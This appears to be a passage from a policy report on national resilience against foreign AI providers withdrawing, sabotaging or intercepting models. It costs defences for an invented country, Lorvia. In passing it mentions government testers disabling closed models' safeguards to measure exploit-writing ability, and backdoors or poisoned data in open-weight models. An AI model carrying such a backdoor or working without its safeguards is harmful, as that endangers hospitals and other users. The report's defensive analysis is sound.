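The hospital may have to accept a weaker model as well. In July 2026, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, then the newest leading open-weight model, 41 tasks that involved exploiting recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It scored 32%, against 24% for the previous best open-weight model. It never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so in 20 tasks on average. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from them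 than the testers did. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that much defensive work, such as sorting security logs and reviewing code, does not need the strongest model. The same is probably true of discharge letters.

They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs three to five billion dollars, or $30,000 to $50,000 a chip. At that price, the 64 chips that Kimi K3's developer recommends as a minimum would cost about two to three million dollars, but one such installation could not serve a whole country. They estimate that enough domestic capacity to run government and critical services would cost between tens and the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and describe this as only an order-of-magnitude figure.

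Suppose Lorvia spends €40 million on machines that last five years and €2 million a year on running them, for an average of €10 million a year. The machines sit idle until a cut-off. The hospitals and the grid company then need five days to switch to the local model, which from then on prevents three-quarters of the daily harm. As before, finding a full replacement takes 120 days.

| | No standby | With the standby |
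|---|---|---|
| Loss if the home state withdraws both models | €840 million | €236 million |
| Expected loss from refusing its demand | €210 million | €59 million |
| Does Lorvia drop its €100 million tax? | Yes | No |
| Chance of a withdrawal in a year | 0.75% | 2% |
| Expected harm in a year | €11.3 million | €4.7 million |

On these invented figures, standby machines used only in a crisis would save Lorvia about €6.6 million a year, which is less than they cost. They would be a better purchase if the hospitals used them every day for discharge letters. Less text would then reach Alder and the shared cloud company, and during a cut-off the letters could wait while the machines handled emergency calls.

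Lorvia would also have to store the weights before it needed them. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), the press release for Woodward and Rogoyski's paper, warns that if Washington restricted Chinese open-weight models and asked allies to do the same, one government would control both a country's main supply and its fallback. The Little Tech Association, which represents American start-ups, has urged Washington to distinguish models that a foreign adversary operates remotely from published weights that someone runs at home. A rule like that would not restrict the fallback.

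### Pinned versions, contracts and tests

Pinning a model version protects a customer from new weights but not from new filters. It also happened to help in June 2026, when Anthropic's older models stayed available and customers who had pinned one of them lost nothing. Pinning would not help against an order covering every American model, because the provider couldn't serve the old version either.

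Rollback rights have the same limit. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day because it had kept a copy and wanted to go back. A contract can require a provider to keep old versions and give notice before retiring them, but it can't guarantee notice of a government order that takes effect immediately. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, customers in June usually had no contractual remedy.

Tests work better against sabotage, though they detect a general decline in quality more easily than a backdoor. Shelby suggests regularly giving a model cases with known answers and deciding in advance how many wrong answers count as a failure. A single hospital would struggle to collect the roughly 1,800 cases needed to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87%, but Lorvia's 40 Alder hospitals could do it together with 45 cases each. If this cut the time to notice a faulty update from 60 days to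 20, the expected harm from such updates would fall from €6 million to €2 million a year. Shared testing is probably much cheaper than the standby machines.

Testing a replacement in advance also protects against withdrawal. Lorvia's hospitals needed 120 days partly because each had to show that a new model was safe for patients, and they could do most of that work before any withdrawal. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that national expertise in testing would cost a country tens of millions of dollars a year, including the cost of training people to run the systems. Testers of hosted models need the provider's cooperation and its government's consent, which Britain's AI Security Institute lost in September 2026 and regained in October. Nobody can revoke testers' access to weights they already hold.

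### Practising work without AI

Shelby sorts a firm's AI systems by what happens if they disappear. The firm can replace some of them with another model in acceptable time, and can do without others for a while by going back to older methods. The rest have no alternative, so the service stops if the model becomes unavailable.

A system can move from the middle group to the last without anyone deciding to move it. Suppose a bank's AI assistant answers routine calls, and its call centre can take over during an outage. If the bank then lays off its call-centre staff because the assistant works well, the written plan stays the same but nobody is left to carry it out. Shelby argues that a fallback protects a firm only if the firm still has staff who know the work and practise it. A company that adopts AI to save on staff can therefore lose its fallback for an AI outage.

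Drills help against more threats than any other defence here. They reduce the daily harm from a withdrawal and from ordinary outages, which end before a standby model is running. Staff who can work without a model can also switch it off when they suspect tampering or a leak, instead of using it until a replacement arrives.

Suppose drills cut what Lorvian hospitals lose when their models are unavailable from €6 million a day to €4 million. With a 120-day replacement time, the country's expected harm would fall by about €2.9 million a year: €1.8 million from withdrawals, €1 million from faults at the shared cloud company and €0.1 million from attacks there. That would justify spending up to €48,000 a year on drills at each of the 60 hospitals. On these figures, Lorvia would still drop its tax under threat, because losing both models would cost it €600 million, and a 25% chance of that is worse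 than losing €100 million.

Nobody appears to have published a timed exercise in which a hospital or bank replaced its model provider. The closest real case, the Pentagon's removal of Claude, may still have been unfinished in November, more than two months after its 180-day deadline.

### Rules for critical suppliers

Britain and the EU both supervise companies that supply technology to the financial sector. Britain's critical third parties regime started overseeing its first companies on 13 July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names them as the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Oracle's British company. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3.

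None of the nine providers on the UK's July list of critical third parties is a specialist AI developer. In January the Treasury Committee called for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) reports that the committee welcomed the list but said ministers might need to add particular AI firms as banks used them more.

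Designated companies must manage risks to the services that the financial system relies on, and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. The regulators oversee only the resilience of those services. Their oversight might extend to an AI model that a bank rents through Amazon or Google, but only if they classified model access as a critical service.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Firms must keep registers of their technology contracts, and EU regulators used these to choose critical suppliers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They named 19 in November 2025, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A lead overseer can demand information, carry out inspections, make recommendations and sometimes seek fines,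 according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

The EU list has no specialist AI company either, but one will probably join it. Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that on 2 December Marc Andries, who helps run the oversight, said AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future. He gave no timetable.

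Oversight has had little time to work, and it doesn't prevent every failure. Google's cloud had an hours-long outage in October 2026 and Microsoft had a 24-hour one in November, when both were already on the British and EU oversight lists. Failures at suppliers caused about 29% of the 3,383 major technology incidents that EU financial firms reported for 2025, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Two-thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption.

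Neither scheme could stop a lawful withdrawal. If the EU had designated Anthropic before June 2026, EU overseers could have inspected the company and asked to see its contingency plans, but they could not have issued an American export licence. A fine for obeying the US order would not have brought the models back. European supervisors may also have limited control over American parent companies, since the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*).

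The duties on customers are more useful here. British financial firms must set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service, which is much like W, the longest a service can safely go without its model. They must show that they could stay within that limit in "severe but plausible" conditions, and after June 2026 a bank can hardly call a withdrawal implausible. DORA requires contracts to cover continuity, the return of data, inspection and the customer's right to leave. In July, EU supervisors told financial firms what they expected on risks from advanced AI but placed no new legal duties on AI providers, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA*. These rules cover only finance, so a hospital or power company would need similar rules from its own regulator.

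### Promises between governments

A country can ask the provider's home state to promise continued access. Woodward and Rogoyski want agreements like those that protect energy and defence supplies, with published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies, and compensation or other remedies. They also want home states to keep models available to allied cyber agencies and infrastructure operators when everyone else loses access. The US government improvised a similar arrangement for a few trusted partners in June.

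Even a promise of notice helps, because 30 days' warning is as useful as cutting the replacement time by 30 days. If the home state withdrew both of Lorvia's models, that much warning would save the country €210 million.

The home state might not keep its promise, though. The 2025 American rules that favoured 18 close allies lasted four months. NDTV Profit reported that Britain's AI minister would not vouch for how long the testing access Britain regained in October would last. A promise can also come with conditions, as when the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American technology. A country that accepts such conditions to protect its access gives up some of the freedom to decide that it was trying to protect.

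### The American proposal to protect AI as infrastructure

ARI wants the US president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, alongside energy and water. A federal agency would then lead on AI security, companies would have to report serious cyber incidents, and the government would work with them on standards for data centres and models. The proposal has to overcome a precedent from 2024, when the White House declined to designate space or the bioeconomy. Officials said space was already part of many other sectors and the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough.

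The argument about space could apply equally to AI, which is also spread across other sectors. ARI replies that no regulator is equipped to handle AI's risks, and that AI faces threats other sectors don't, such as poisoned training data and stolen weights.

Foreign customers would benefit from better security at American providers, since a hacker who tampers with a model can harm a Dutch hospital as easily as an American one. But the designation would not restrain the US government, so foreign customers would remain just as exposed to its orders. ARI expects the lead agency to help coordinate powers such as the Defense Production Act, the law the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic.

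### Domestic and shared models

A country could try to build its own leading model. Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single training run for such a model to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. They conclude that only the United States and China are on a credible path to building one independently.

Matching an older model is much cheaper. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which reduces it by a factor of more than 20 over three years. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 could therefore cost single-digit millions in 2026. Adapting an existing open-weight model to a national language costs about as much, but the adapted model inherits any backdoor in the original.

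British and EU AI projects are much smaller than those of the leading companies. A group of British firms is building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that draws about 5 megawatts. A training cluster at one of the leading companies draws 25 to 35 times as much. The EU's InvestAI programme hopes to raise €200 billion and start four or five computing centres with about 100,000 chips each, while SpaceXAI has about 550,000 chips at a single site. European industry also pays about twice as much as American industry for electricity, and the chips come from abroad. In June 2026 the EU announced a European Technological Sovereignty Package to reduce reliance on American technology companies, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

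Countries can share some of these costs. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) proposes that states outside the United States and China specialise in different parts of AI and coordinate. Sharing works well for testing, training data and skilled staff, because one country's use doesn't reduce another's. It works less well for standby machines. If the United States cut off five European countries on the same day, all five would need the shared machines at once, so they would have to buy nearly as many together as they would separately.

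A domestic model also gives the country's own government more opportunity to read what people type or shut the service down. Some citizens might trust that government less than they trust a foreign company.

### What "sovereign" products change

Most governments that want more control over AI buy products less ambitious than a national model. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University policy brief, reviewed the products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to these governments. It found that the products give real control over data and computing but often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the companies selling them.

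| Form | Example | What it protects | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American company runs the cloud and adds controls | Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud | Stored data, if the customer holds the encryption keys | American law still applies; a hosted model must still decrypt text to read it |
| A local company runs American technology | France's S3NS, which uses Google's cloud technology | Data, against most foreign legal demands | Reliance on American software and updates |
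| Local staff run a disconnected copy | Google Distributed Cloud | Data, and continuity after a sudden shutdown | The software ages without updates; some copies may be less isolated than their sellers suggest |

Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues read this as an admission that American law still applies to them. OpenAI's partner countries can adapt its models to local needs but can't inspect or change the underlying systems. OpenAI also shelved its planned computing project in Britain, which shows that a company can change its plans without any order from Washington.

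National AI projects show the same pattern. About 70% of those tracked by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of the partners are American. Woodward and Rogoyski report the think tank's conclusion that countries building data centres to avoid relying on American cloud providers mostly end up relying on American chips instead.

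Critics of self-sufficiency also argue that it costs more than it saves. Large cloud companies can supply computing power faster and more cheaply than governments starting from nothing, partly because they can bargain harder with Nvidia, according to Quartz. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that a country with limited funds almost certainly gets more protection today from securing essential services than from training a national model, because attackers who use AI have so far mostly exploited old weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords.

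This is a strong argument against copying the leading companies, but a weaker one against a modest fallback, because a comparison of ordinary prices leaves out the harm from a cut-off and the concessions a country might make to avoid one. Lorvia's standby would still pay for itself if it cost €6 million a year instead of €10 million. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) treats sovereignty as a range of strategies for making independent decisions, not as something a country either has or lacks. On that view, a country can rent the best American models for most work and keep its own capacity for the few services that can't stop. The Stanford brief also advises governments to keep access to leading models while widening their choices, for instance with open-source AI. Since June 2026 the US government has likewise told its national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers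 and keep operational control of their systems.

### Defences against the four threats

The table assumes that a customer uses each defence alone and maintains it properly.

| Defence | Interception | Sabotage | Withdrawal | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider, same home state | Worse if both receive text | Allows a switch once someone notices | Helps if only one company stops | Weakens the provider's, not the home state's |
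| Second provider, different home state | Worse: a second government may demand text | Allows a switch once someone notices | Strong, if the second can take over the work | Weakens both home states' |
| Open-weight model run locally | Strong against the provider and its home state; depends on local security | Closes the update channel; leaves flaws from training | Strong for the version held, not for later ones | Strong if it can carry essential work |
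| Pinned version with rollback rights | No effect | Stops new weights, not new filters; delays repairs | Little, though an order may miss older models | Little |
| Testing and inspection | Little | Finds lower quality more easily than backdoors | Shortens replacement if done in advance | Helps by shortening replacement |
| Guarantees between governments | No effect unless they cover data | Little | Gives notice or exemptions, if the home state keeps its word | Makes threats costlier; may require concessions |
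| Domestic or shared model | Strong against foreign legal demands; more exposure to the country's own government | Removes the foreign provider; local insiders and hackers remain | Strong, except for new chips | Reduced, but chip suppliers keep some |
| Practised work without AI | Lets staff stop sending text after a leak | Lets staff switch off a suspect model | Reduces the daily harm | Reduces it, often not enough alone |
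| Rules for critical suppliers | Some help through security duties | Some help through incident reports | Cannot stop a lawful order; can make customers prepare | Little |
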